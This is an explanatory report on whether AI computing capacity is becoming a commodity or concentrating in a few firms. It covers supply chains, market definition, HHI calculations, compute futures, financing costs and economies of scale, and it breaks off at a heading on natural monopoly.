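# Market Structure of Computing Capacity: Commodity Supply or Concentration

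## How computing capacity is produced, sold and measured

Computing capacity, or compute, is the ability to run calculations on specialised chips for a period of time. Sellers usually price it by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The chips are AI accelerators, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell. Others are chips that large technology companies design for their own data centres, of which Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. Large AI models require accelerators both during development and every time someone uses them, so anyone who makes or offers such a model must own or rent this capacity. Economists and competition authorities disagree about what kind of market this is.

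### From chip design to finished application

Designing a new chip such as an Nvidia accelerator takes thousands of engineers years of work and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Cadence, Synopsys and Arm supply most of the design software and ready-made circuit blocks. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For AI accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only firm that sells machines precise enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC also does most of the work of joining processor and memory into one package, which is itself a demanding step.

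Server makers such as Dell then build the accelerators into machines, which go into data centres that supply electricity, cooling and a network. Electricity is the largest running cost, so the industry often states a site's size in megawatts. The *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer firm whose main business is renting out accelerators), lists over 850 megawatts of active power across 43 data centres at the end of 2025, and about 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power in all. Contracted power may not be usable for years, and even delivered chips may take weeks or months to start work.

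The owner of a data centre may keep the capacity for its own use or rent it out as a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the biggest cloud providers. They are also hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners, a group that includes Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Cloud providers' customers include frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. Software firms build the labs' models into applications such as coding assistants and customer-service tools. A firm is upstream of the firms that buy its product and downstream of its suppliers. For example, TSMC is upstream of Nvidia, and OpenAI is downstream of Microsoft's data centres.

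### Training and inference

A model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. No single chip could do this for a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work. Each chip takes part of the data or part of the model and calculates changes to the numbers. The chips must then combine their results before starting the next step. They repeat this many times, and one slow connection delays all the others. The OECD says training requires thousands of GPUs that exchange data continuously at very high speed. A developer therefore needs all the chips at once, on one fast network, usually for weeks. Ten thousand chips spread across a thousand buildings and connected by slow links would be nearly useless for training a large model.

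Inference, or running a trained model, is easy to divide among servers because each user's question is independent of the others. Each question needs only enough chips to hold the model, which means a single server for many models and a rack of linked servers for the largest. An operator can add servers in small lots and place them in different cities, closer to users, to cut the delay before an answer arrives. CoreWeave uses smaller sites near customers for inference and larger ones for training, where delay matters less.

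This difference determines which suppliers can compete for which work. A firm with fifty good servers can sell inference capacity but cannot bid for a frontier training run at any price.

### How capacity changes hands

The simplest way to buy computing capacity is on demand. A customer starts a server, pays for the hours it runs and shuts it down, with no guarantee that one will be available next time. Buyers who need guaranteed capacity reserve it in advance. Under its June 2026 terms for government customers, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets them book accelerators up to eight weeks ahead for up to six months, in blocks of 1 to 64 servers located close together on a fast network (AWS, 2026).

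Larger customers sign contracts for one to several years, commonly on a take-or-pay basis, meaning they pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. Most of CoreWeave's business works this way. At the end of 2025, its committed contracts averaged about five years, up from four a year earlier, and covered $60.7 billion of future business, compared with revenue of $5.1 billion for the year. CoreWeave also borrows against these contracts to buy the chips. A new competitor without signed customers will find it harder to raise money on those terms.

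At the top end of the market, providers sell access to whole clusters. According to Glenn Lockwood, a researcher who documents the industry on a personal site, CoreWeave customers pay 15 to 25 percent of the contract value up front and the rest monthly. CoreWeave maintains the hardware and guarantees exclusive access to perhaps 95 percent of the GPUs each month. Some of these deals are tied to other arrangements. In November 2024 Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic, which named AWS its primary training partner. Nvidia has agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave fails to sell through 2032. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. The hourly price is one of several terms in such arrangements, so published hourly prices capture only part of the deal.

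Some capacity never reaches the market because its owner uses it. Capacity that an owner offers to outsiders is called merchant capacity. Google runs its own models and its search and advertising systems on its chips, and also rents some out. Meta uses its accelerators largely to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and to train models. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, splits hyperscalers' use into cloud rental, in-house labs and in-house products, but Epoch's researchers say they do not know which of these takes the most.

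### The economic terms

A commodity is a good that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, so sellers compete on price. Wheat of a given grade is the standard example, since a miller has no reason to care which farm it came from. The OECD notes that in the AI supply chain, ordinary memory chips follow industry standards and have become more like commodities, and that their makers run large factories and face prices that swing widely.

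People who compare compute to electricity often conflate two meanings of "utility". A metered utility is a service that customers use as needed and pay for by the unit, such as household electricity. A regulated utility is a firm, such as a town's water company, whose prices or terms a public authority controls because one supplier can serve the whole market most cheaply. This condition is called natural monopoly. A second set of water mains under the same streets, for example, would double the cost without supplying more water. On-demand cloud servers are already a metered utility, but that does not show whether compute is a natural monopoly.

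The US Department of Justice and FTC's *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (1997) define a seller's market power as the ability to profitably keep prices above competitive levels for a significant period. The only petrol station on a long stretch of desert road has market power. Duration matters for compute because a shortage can push prices up for a year and then end as new data centres open.

Vertical integration means that one firm operates at two or more successive stages of production, as a brewery does when it owns pubs. Owning pubs may save the brewery money. The brewery may also try to weaken rival pubs by refusing to supply them or supplying them on worse terms, which economists call foreclosure. Integration is already common in AI. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, divides the supply chain into five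 layers: computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The big listed American AI firms worked in two of these layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three to four. Google works in all five, from designing TPUs to putting its Gemini models into a consumer assistant.

### Drawing a market and measuring it

To measure how concentrated a market is, officials must first decide what belongs in it. The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition* sets out the method American officials use. It is part of the 2023 merger guidelines, which the agencies kept under the second Trump administration, according to the Global Legal Post. Products share a market when buyers can reasonably use one in place of another. One common test is whether a single firm controlling every seller in a proposed market, such as all on-demand hours of one Nvidia chip in the United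 States, could profit from a small but lasting price rise, often 5 percent. If it could, the proposed market stands, because too few customers would leave to make the rise unprofitable. If it could not, the market is too narrow, and officials can widen it to include close substitutes, such as older chips or capacity in another country.

Suppose a hypothetical firm sells 1,000 hours of computing at $2.00 each, and each hour costs $1.10 to supply, for a profit of $900. If it raises the price to $2.10, it makes $1.00 an hour and needs to sell only 900 hours to earn the same profit. The increase therefore raises profit if sales fall by fewer than 100 hours, or 10 percent.

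A valid market can contain narrower valid markets. Clusters large enough for frontier training might be their own market even if all accelerator hours also form one. A market can be as narrow as one customer where sellers negotiate each deal separately and buyers cannot easily resell, which may be the case when a lab signs for a whole cluster.

Once the boundary is in place, the usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

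HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms, A, B, C and D, had 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of all accelerators, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared shares, would be 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so A, with four times D's share, adds sixteen times as much to the index. The index ranges from near 0, for many small firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here about 3.3. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the agencies generally regard 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated. If C and D merged, the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400. The agencies presume that a merger does harm if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated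 market.

Now suppose that A uses all its chips itself. Among firms that rent capacity out, B has 50 percent, C about 33 and D about 17, and the index is roughly 3,890, even though each firm owns the same chips as before. A high index is also weaker evidence of market power than it looks. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that measures concentration in each layer of the supply chain with the HHI, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers.

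### Three ways of counting

Published figures on who holds AI compute differ for the same reason that the index for the four firms changed.

One way to measure computing capacity is to count the chips each company owns. Epoch AI does this from chip makers' sales and disclosures, and converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak calculation rate. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chips may run slower than their peak rate on real work. Rented chips count towards the cloud company that owns them, not the lab that uses them.

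Another approach is to add up cloud companies' revenue. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure this way, below the threshold for high concentration, and labels it a proxy for installed capacity. The proxy is rough because cloud revenue includes storage and ordinary servers that have little to do with AI, and excludes capacity that owners keep for their own use. Revenue is a much better measure of who sells capacity to outside customers.

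The remaining approach is to measure who runs work on the chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates this for five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five together probably used less than half. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned about 71 percent at that date. These figures are compatible because much of the hyperscalers' compute does work other than these developers'. Use is also the hardest of these measures to estimate. For example, when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, the compute could be counted as Microsoft's or OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that such choices change a developer's estimate by around 10 to 25 percent.

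Three companies show how much the counts can differ. The entries are for around the end of 2025, when Meta had no cloud business and Anthropic rented nearly all its capacity.

| What one counts | What it is good for | Meta | Anthropic | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Who controls the hardware | Large | Almost nothing | Large |
| Cloud revenue | Who sells to outsiders | Nothing | Nothing | Large |
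| Chips used by AI developers | Who builds and runs models | Large | Large | Nothing |

Claims about concentration in compute are hard to judge without knowing which part of the market they describe, and the three main positions focus on different parts. Those who expect compute to become a commodity argue that more and more owners are renting out much the same chips, so buyers will shop on price and no seller will keep a high margin for long. Those who expect concentration argue that the cost of chips, power and sites will leave capacity with a few very large owners, who can then use it against the labs and software firms that depend on them. A third group argues that data-centre owners of every size are also customers, and that lasting power belongs to the chip makers, who decide what those owners can buy, when, and at what price.

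## The case that computing capacity is becoming a commodity

### Computing by the meter

Computer scientists expected firms to sell metered computing long before anyone rented out an AI accelerator. In a 1961 speech at MIT, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, said that computing might someday become a public utility like the telephone system. McCarthy was thinking of time-sharing, in which many customers use one large machine at once and each pays only for the capacity they use. Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, developed the idea in *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966), comparing a future computing industry with electric power.

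General Electric, Tymshare and others rented out time on large machines over telephone lines in the 1960s and 1970s, but small computers became so cheap that most customers bought their own. Nicholas Carr, an American writer on business and technology, revived the comparison between computing and electricity in *The Big Switch* (2008). Around 1900 many factories generated their own power, and most of them stopped once large central stations could deliver it for less. Carr expected companies to give up their private computer rooms in the same way.

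Amazon began renting out small servers in 2006 for ten cents an hour, and ordinary cloud computing is now a metered utility, but it has not become much of a commodity. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business made about $40 billion of operating profit on $108 billion of revenue, according to its accounts. Part of that profit is a normal return on expensive buildings and machines, but sellers of a true commodity rarely keep such margins for long. An early attempt to trade cloud capacity also went badly. In 2014 a group of technologists and exchange operators launched the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, where firms could buy and sell spare capacity. According to The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026), standardising ordinary processors proved too difficult, and integrating different kinds of cloud capacity cost too much.

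AI services are now moving to usage-based pricing too. According to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, AI providers used to charge a flat subscription and slow customers down when capacity ran short. In April 2026 Anthropic began moving its business customers to $20 per seat plus a charge for each token, the small chunk of text a model reads or writes. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that in China, DataCanvas bills for computing in a unit called "one degree of compute". "Degree" is the everyday Chinese word for a kilowatt-hour.

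Metered billing alone doesn't make computing a commodity, as the ordinary cloud shows. Those who expect AI accelerators to come closer point out that AI customers often ask for a particular Nvidia chip by name, which gives traders a more uniform product than the ordinary cloud's hundreds of server types.

### How new sellers push rents down

Amazon, CoreWeave and many smaller firms all rent out Nvidia's H100 chip, which does the same arithmetic whichever firm owns it. Common software helps customers move between these firms. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework, and pack each job into a container, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. A container that works on an H100 in one data centre will usually work on an H100 in another. When it does, customers have little reason to pay one seller more than another.

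High rents should then attract more sellers. Suppose that a chip, with its share of the server, network and building, costs $40,000 and lasts five years. Its owner rents it out for 7,000 hours a year, about 80 percent of the time, and spends $0.60 on power and upkeep for each of those hours. (These are round numbers for illustration.) At a rent of $3.00 the owner clears $2.40 an hour, or $16,800 a year, and recovers the outlay in under two and a half years. Anyone who can borrow the money and find a site with power will want to do the same. Their chips add to the supply, and rents fall until a new chip only just pays for itself. Ignoring interest, that happens at:

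$40,000 ÷ 35,000 hours + $0.60 ≈ $1.74 an hour

Rents need not settle at that level. Chips and buildings take time to arrive, so owners who order during a shortage may all switch on their machines in a glut. By then they have spent the $40,000, and renting at any price above $0.60 beats leaving the chip idle. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) models this formally for a network of data centres. In its model, the price of an AI request covers energy at the local electricity price, a premium when the site reaches its power limit, and a scarcity charge for chip time, which falls to zero when chips stand idle. Owners therefore earn back the cost of their chips only while chips are scarce. That would make compute an unpleasant business, though makers of memory chips live with similar swings.

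Existing customers and owners can add to the supply as well. Kelly Littlepage, who runs the trading firm OneChronos, told Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) that once spot markets exist, every buyer becomes a potential reseller. A lab with a three-year contract could sublet its chips in a quiet month. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats the market rent as the value of the last chip-hour that a hyperscaler uses internally. If an in-house job is worth less than that, a profit-maximising firm should rent the chip out. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, describes Meta and xAI as entering the resale business with chips they bought before memory prices jumped. Their arrival supports the argument that new suppliers can enter the market, but a firm that builds the same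 fleet today pays more for it, so not all newcomers compete on equal terms.

If computing capacity is becoming a commodity, lasting profits in AI must come from something other than owning the machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds this into its economic model as an assumption, not a result. The rationale is that anyone can rent broadly similar accelerators, so competition drives down the return on hardware, while a trained model and its brand still command a markup.

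Evidence from rental markets is harder to interpret. In 2026 people began renting cheap GPUs on vast.ai, an online marketplace, to mine a cryptocurrency called Pearl. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that the share of budget GPUs in use rose from about 57 to 94 percent, and their median price rose by 38 percent. Rents for data-centre chips such as the H100, which miners mostly left alone, rose by 15 percent over the same period, so the study attributes the 23-point difference to mining. It calls the price response "consistent with a commodity market", but a monopolist would also raise its price when demand jumped. A better test would be whether the higher rents drew in more machines and then fell back. The episode also involved small cards, so it is weak evidence about clusters for training large models.

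### Who makes the case

Most of the loudest advocates sell services that a commodity market needs. CME Group (2026), which runs major oil and grain futures exchanges, announced in May that it would launch compute futures with the data firm Silicon Data. CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, called compute "the new oil of the 21st century". The contracts would settle against Silicon Data's rental indexes, which are average prices for renting a given chip for an hour. Silicon Data's backers include DRW, a Chicago trading firm whose founder, Don Wilson, said in the same announcement that compute will become the largest commodity in the world. AI Street's *Turning Computing Power Into a Tradable Asset* quotes Wilson predicting that spending on compute will overtake spending on oil within ten years.

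These firms have close ties. Kutler (2026), in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, reports that Wilson co-founded the marketplace Compute Exchange with Carmen Li, who also runs Silicon Data, and that Silicon Data's indexes draw partly on the marketplace's data. In August 2026, CME's venture arm and DRW invested in Silicon Data. CME thus has a stake in the company whose prices would settle its contracts, and DRW has a stake in both the index and one of its sources.

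Ornn, a younger rival, publishes its own index and has a partnership with Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. Ornn's co-founder Wayne Nelms told Semafor in *The future of AI is an AI futures market* that compute "is going to be the next big commodity in the world". Even the people with the most to gain, though, describe compute as not quite a commodity yet. Ornn's lead investor agrees with Nelms in a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*, but also says that sellers still negotiate prices deal by deal and that the market lacks the benchmarks and hedging tools that oil has had for decades. Li likewise described compute markets as "highly fragmented" when CME Group announced its plans.

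Futures trading could help create a commodity market in computing capacity by making it easier for new firms to borrow. Li told Semafor that financing is difficult because nobody knows how to measure the risk. With a futures market, a newcomer that lacks CoreWeave's long contracts could lock in today's rent for later months and show lenders a more predictable income. The hedge would protect it from falling prices but not from failing to rent out its machines. Large firms would also have to trade, and they may not want to. Wilson has said that hyperscalers benefit from opaque and bundled pricing.

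The US government, by contrast, is interested in access. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that startups and academics could get large-scale capacity. According to the plan, large-scale users must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which most academics and many startups cannot afford. The plan noted that spot and forward markets had solved this problem for other goods. This argument for making compute tradable assumes that compute is enough like those goods for the same solution to work.

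The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, cites the plan in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). In that document, the CFTC calls compute a "scarce, capital-intensive commodity" but doubts that it is yet uniform enough to underlie futures. These positions are consistent because American law counts almost any good or service with a futures contract as a commodity, apart from onions and cinema box-office receipts. The legal label therefore does not indicate how competitive the market is.

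### Oil, electricity and freight

The comparison with oil is mainly about scale and finance. Crude oil varies from field to field, yet traders settled on a few benchmark crudes, such as West Texas Intermediate, and priced the rest at a premium or discount. Brett Harrison, who runs an exchange that lists GPU contracts, told Semafor that the new markets are meant to establish an equivalent for compute. In August CME Group (2026) chose Nvidia's H100 and the newer B200 as the chips for its first two contracts. If the comparison holds, compute can vary as long as it has a benchmark that buyers trust and a stable way to price everything else against it.

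Oil can be stored, however, so a trader who thinks the price will rise can fill a tank and wait, and stocks soften a shortage. An unused hour of chip time is lost. Li told Semafor that the closest analogies for compute are oil and electricity because both are hard to store or transport, but that describes electricity much better than oil. Electricity prices change by the hour and by place because supply has to match demand at every moment, and few customers can wait for a cheaper hour.

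Unlike electricity, compute also ages. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim on a good that buyers cannot store, that goes out of date as new chips appear, and that comes from sellers who may go bankrupt. Shipping may be a closer match, because a day of a ship's time is lost if nobody hires it, ships age, and owners tend to order new ones all at once when rates are high. AI Street notes that freight became fully tradable as its market matured in the 1990s, with contracts on the Baltic Dry Index, a measure of the cost of hiring bulk cargo ships.

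### Bandi's estimate of what compute is worth

Federico Bandi, a finance professor at Johns Hopkins University, treats compute as an asset class in *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (July 2026). He places the compute market between the firms that build data centres and the firms that make AI models. The price of compute reflects both the costs of chips, energy and buildings and the value of training and running models, which ultimately depends on how widely people will use AI. A futures price would therefore combine many traders' forecasts of the AI economy into one public number.

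Among the works that Bandi cites is a 2002 model of electricity prices by the economists Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon. A forward price is one that two parties agree today for delivery later. For a good that keeps, storage ties the forward price to today's price. If the forward price rose too far above today's, traders would buy now, store the good and sell it forward, which would close the gap. Electricity offers no such trade, so the forward price depends on what people expect and on who is more anxious to avoid a surprise. Bessembinder and Lemmon's result takes this form:

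F − E[S] = α + β·Var(S) + γ·Skew(S), with β < 0 and γ > 0

F is the forward price and E[S] is the spot price that people expect at delivery. Var(S) measures how much the spot price varies, and Skew(S) measures how prone it is to upward spikes. *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026) explains that uncertain prices make generators want to sell ahead, which pulls the forward price down, while the threat of spikes makes electricity retailers want to buy ahead, which pushes it up. For compute, data-centre owners would stand in for the generators, and AI labs and software firms for the retailers. A forward price for H100 hours would then reflect these pressures as well as the expected spot price. It could exceed the expected spot price because labs fear a shortage more than owners fear a glut.

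Bandi also estimates, in a result the CFTC quotes, that the world's compute installed by the last quarter of 2025 provides a gross service flow of about $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4 to 4.0 percent of US GDP. This service flow is the value of using the compute, whether or not its owners rent it out. National accountants similarly estimate the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. A chip that rents for $2.50 an hour all year brings in about $22,000, so the range equals the annual rent on roughly 20 million to 60 million such chips.

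The estimate shows why exchanges are interested, but it cannot show that compute is a commodity. It puts a price on hours that nobody sells, much as rent is estimated for owner-occupied homes. If owners offered all those hours for rent at once, the price would drop. For scale, CoreWeave's entire 2025 revenue was about 1 percent of Bandi's lower figure. Even among the hours that are sold, the CFTC understands that private deals account for most of the value, and their prices are mostly secret.

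### A single dominant chip maker

Hours of H100 time are interchangeable, to the extent that they are, because one company designed every H100, whereas wheat is interchangeable because many farms grow the same crop. That is a strange basis for a commodity, and it affects the argument about entry. In the example above, rents fell to $1.74 an hour because a chip and everything around it cost $40,000. If Nvidia charged $10,000 more, the break-even rent would rise to about $2.03. Every seller would face the same increase, so competing sellers would pass it on to customers.

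Nvidia could also take the profit that is supposed to attract new sellers. At a rent of $3.00, the chip earns $84,000 over its five years after power and upkeep. If buyers expected that rent to last, they would pay far more than $40,000 for the chip, and Nvidia could raise its price until they had little profit left. High rents would then bring in few new sellers.

A business can sell a commodity and still depend on a supplier with great market power. In the 1990s Dell, Compaq and many others sold nearly identical personal computers with Intel processors and Microsoft's Windows. They competed fiercely on price and earned thin margins, while Intel and Microsoft earned large ones. Renting out chips could likewise become a low-margin business even if the chip maker keeps its market power. Customers might still not get cheap compute, since they could pay the chip maker's margin instead of the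 cloud provider's.

### Electricity as a regulated monopoly

Anyone who compares compute with electricity must also account for how the electricity industry developed. From 1907, American states set up commissions to control power companies' rates, and the companies typically came to hold exclusive territories. Britain nationalised its industry in 1948. McCarthy compared computing with the telephone system in 1961, when AT&T ran most of the American system as a regulated monopoly, so a computer utility on that model would have been regulated as well as metered.

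These monopolies existed mainly because the wires in the street are a natural monopoly, as water mains are. From the 1990s many governments split the industry, so that power stations competed to supply electricity while the network stayed regulated. Those reforms largely created the electricity market that traders have in mind when they talk about compute.

Computing has no obvious equivalent of the local wires that deliver electricity. Customers reach data centres over internet connections that already carry other traffic, so a second data centre doesn't need a second cable to every customer. The usual argument for a regulated monopoly in electricity distribution therefore doesn't apply to computing. Large data centres may still be cheaper to build and run than small ones, but that claim needs separate evidence.

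Competition among power stations did not always keep prices close to cost either. *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* reports earlier research on California, which found that both market power and traders' dislike of risk drove the gap between forward and expected prices. California had several generators selling an identical product, but when demand is close to capacity and nobody has a stockpile, even a modest-sized generator can raise the price by holding back a plant, because its rivals have nothing left to sell. A shortage of accelerators could give data-centre owners the same opportunity, although a lab can postpone a training run more easily than a city can postpone its evening electricity use.

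## The case that computing capacity concentrates in a few firms

A market can compete on price and still have few sellers. Ordinary memory chips are close to a commodity, yet three companies make most of them. If buyers choose the cheapest chip-hour, a firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut the rest until few remain. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024) quotes a 2013 Forbes article predicting that once cloud services are identical, "only big vendors that can deliver huge economies of scale with margins will survive". The case for concentration is therefore compatible with most of the commodity argument.

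Vipra and Myers West (2023) make the boldest version of the claim in *Computational Power and AI*, calling compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, during the 2023 shortage, when even Microsoft was reportedly rationing its hardware. Some of the dominance they describe therefore came from a scarcity that new factories and data centres could relieve. Concentration will last only if large owners still have lower costs or better supply after the shortage ends.

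### Data centres, networks and power

Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, give three reasons why cloud computing concentrates. Data centres cost a great deal, customers find it expensive to change provider, and developers write more software for the cloud with the most users. Only the first reason concerns the cost of supplying an hour of computing. They quote a congressional antitrust report that called the outlay "bigger than building a cellular network". But the cost of data centres favours large firms only if it rises more slowly than output. If a site with 100,000 chips cost exactly ten times as much as a site with 10,000, an hour of computing would cost the same at both.

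Some costs per machine fall as an owner's fleet grows, because spending on software that assigns jobs to machines, engineers who keep the network running, and security and sales staff rises slowly. Large sites also tend to waste less electricity. Google reports that in 2024 its data centres used about 9 percent more power than the computers inside them, compared with 56 percent for the average site in a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body. Size explains only part of that gap, since many of the surveyed sites are old and a small new site can also be efficient.

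A large owner can also keep its machines busier. Suppose each customer needs ten chips on average, with a standard deviation of ten, and customers' needs vary independently. An owner who wants enough chips for all but the busiest few percent of the time keeps two standard deviations more than the average total need. With 100 customers, that means 1,200 chips, with 17 percent idle on average. With 10,000 customers, it means 102,000 chips, with only 2 percent idle. Growing beyond that size gains almost nothing. Real customers' needs are also less independent than this, because many customers work the same office hours and rush to try the same new models.

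Training large AI models also requires a data centre of a minimum size. Vipra and Myers West estimated that only about 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could host an AI supercomputer. This minimum keeps small owners out of the largest jobs, but it gives a firm ten times that size no advantage over one just above it. Good design can matter more than size. Oracle had about 5 percent of the cloud market in 2023, but Vipra and Myers West credit it with cheaper and faster AI capacity than its larger rivals because it had optimised the cabling between its GPUs.

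Large firms benefit from power contracts mainly by getting power sooner. An H100 draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and cooling. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour that costs 9 cents an hour, so even a 10 percent discount saves less than a cent. Getting power a year before a rival is worth far more, and a hyperscaler can get a power company to invest by promising to pay for decades. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner plans to restart for that purpose. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of published research, argues that a few such customers can shape utilities' investment plans while remaining free to choose among jurisdictions. But newcomers can sign power contracts too, as CoreWeave did for its 3.1 gigawatts.

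### Borrowing money and getting chips

Large firms also borrow more cheaply. Take again the $40,000 chip that runs 7,000 hours a year for five years and costs $0.60 an hour to run. If the owner borrows the whole price at an interest rate r and repays it in equal yearly instalments, each instalment is:

$40,000 × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵)

At 5 percent interest, the instalment is about $9,240 and the owner breaks even at a rent of $1.92 an hour. At 9 percent, the instalment is about $10,280 and the break-even rent rises to $2.07. These rates are realistic. CoreWeave sold bonds at 9.25 percent in May 2025, when the largest hyperscalers could borrow for less than 5 percent. On a fleet of 100,000 chips, the 15-cent difference is about $100 million a year.

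Part of this advantage comes from shifting risk from lenders to shareholders. Lenders accept a low rate from a hyperscaler because its profits from advertising, software or shopping can repay the loan even if the chips stand idle. Its shareholders would then bear the loss. CoreWeave's long contracts narrow the gap in borrowing rates because its lenders can rely on the credit of customers such as Microsoft.

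Larger buyers probably pay less per chip too. A company that orders several hundred thousand accelerators can ask for a discount that a company ordering 500 cannot. Buyers and sellers keep the terms secret, but 10 percent off a $40,000 chip would lower the cost of each hour of the chip's use by about 11 cents.

During a shortage, early delivery matters more than a discount. Marciniak argues that high fixed costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. The H100 shortage fits this argument poorly. According to Vipra and Myers West, Nvidia gave CoreWeave early access to the chip in November 2022. Some observers noted that Nvidia then made its largest allocations to smaller clouds and limited supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all designing their own chips. Microsoft later rented GPUs from CoreWeave in a deal potentially worth billions. The hyperscalers'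 size did not give them priority because Nvidia preferred to strengthen their competitors.

A large owner that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia. Suppose that a design and its software cost $1 billion, and that each chip costs $5,000 less than the Nvidia chip it replaces. The project breaks even at 200,000 chips. A firm that needs 20,000 would spend $50,000 a chip on design and software alone, more than the $40,000 price of the Nvidia chip. Vipra and Myers West estimate that design costs are growing 24 percent a year, which raises the break-even point. Firms that need enough chips to break even still face a drawback, according to Narechania and Sitaraman, because specialised chips are fast at particular tasks but adapt poorly when AI applications change.

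The number of chips a firm uses is what matters here, and a firm can use many without owning data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI, which rents most of its capacity, announced that it would build accelerators of its own design with the chip company Broadcom. Custom chips also create competition in the chip market. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google's TPUs challenge what had been a near-monopoly for Nvidia. Google's investment in TPUs can widen its lead over small data-centre owners while also weakening Nvidia, which supplies both.

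### From revenue to more capacity

Marciniak describes how these advantages could build on each other. Access to compute produces better models, which attract customers and developers, and their payments finance the next round of data centres. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that a lab with a better model can use it to write code and speed up work on the next one, so its lead may reinforce itself. They also cite an estimate that spending on compute to train the most advanced AI systems has roughly tripled each year, so competing costs more each year.

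Whether the loop widens a lead depends on how strongly revenue responds to capacity. Suppose firm A has 1.5 times the capacity of firm B, and both spend all their revenue on the next generation of machines. If revenue rises in proportion to capacity, the ratio stays at 1.5. If revenue rises with capacity to the power of 1.2, so that twice the capacity brings 2.3 times the revenue, A's lead grows to 2.7 times after five rounds. If the power is 0.8, the lead shrinks to 1.1 times. The strong form of the argument holds only if the power is above one, and existing evidence does not settle whether it is. Goldstein and Salib point out that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute, which suggests a power well below one. But revenue may depend more on having the best model than on how much better it is. Korinek and Vipra also think users' inertia makes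 it much harder for competitors to win them away.

AI labs have often overtaken each other. Goldstein and Salib recall that in 2017 Google had ample money and industrial-scale computing, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still moved ahead of it. In 2023 Korinek and Vipra thought OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead, but by November 2024 they counted 16 labs with models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

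However, we can learn little from these reversals about the owners of computing capacity. OpenAI rented its capacity from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Google and Amazon, so the hyperscalers collected rent whichever lab was ahead. Competition among models can be fierce even when a few firms supply the computing capacity.

The loop also depends on revenue to pay for the expansion. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier AI companies operate at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth. AI Now Institute's *What's the real cost of chasing AGI* describes billions going into compute infrastructure, often with government support, "despite shaky business models". If investors and governments are paying for much of the growth, the leaders could lose ground when that funding ends. Firms with large profits from other businesses would be the least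 exposed.

### The test for natural monopoly

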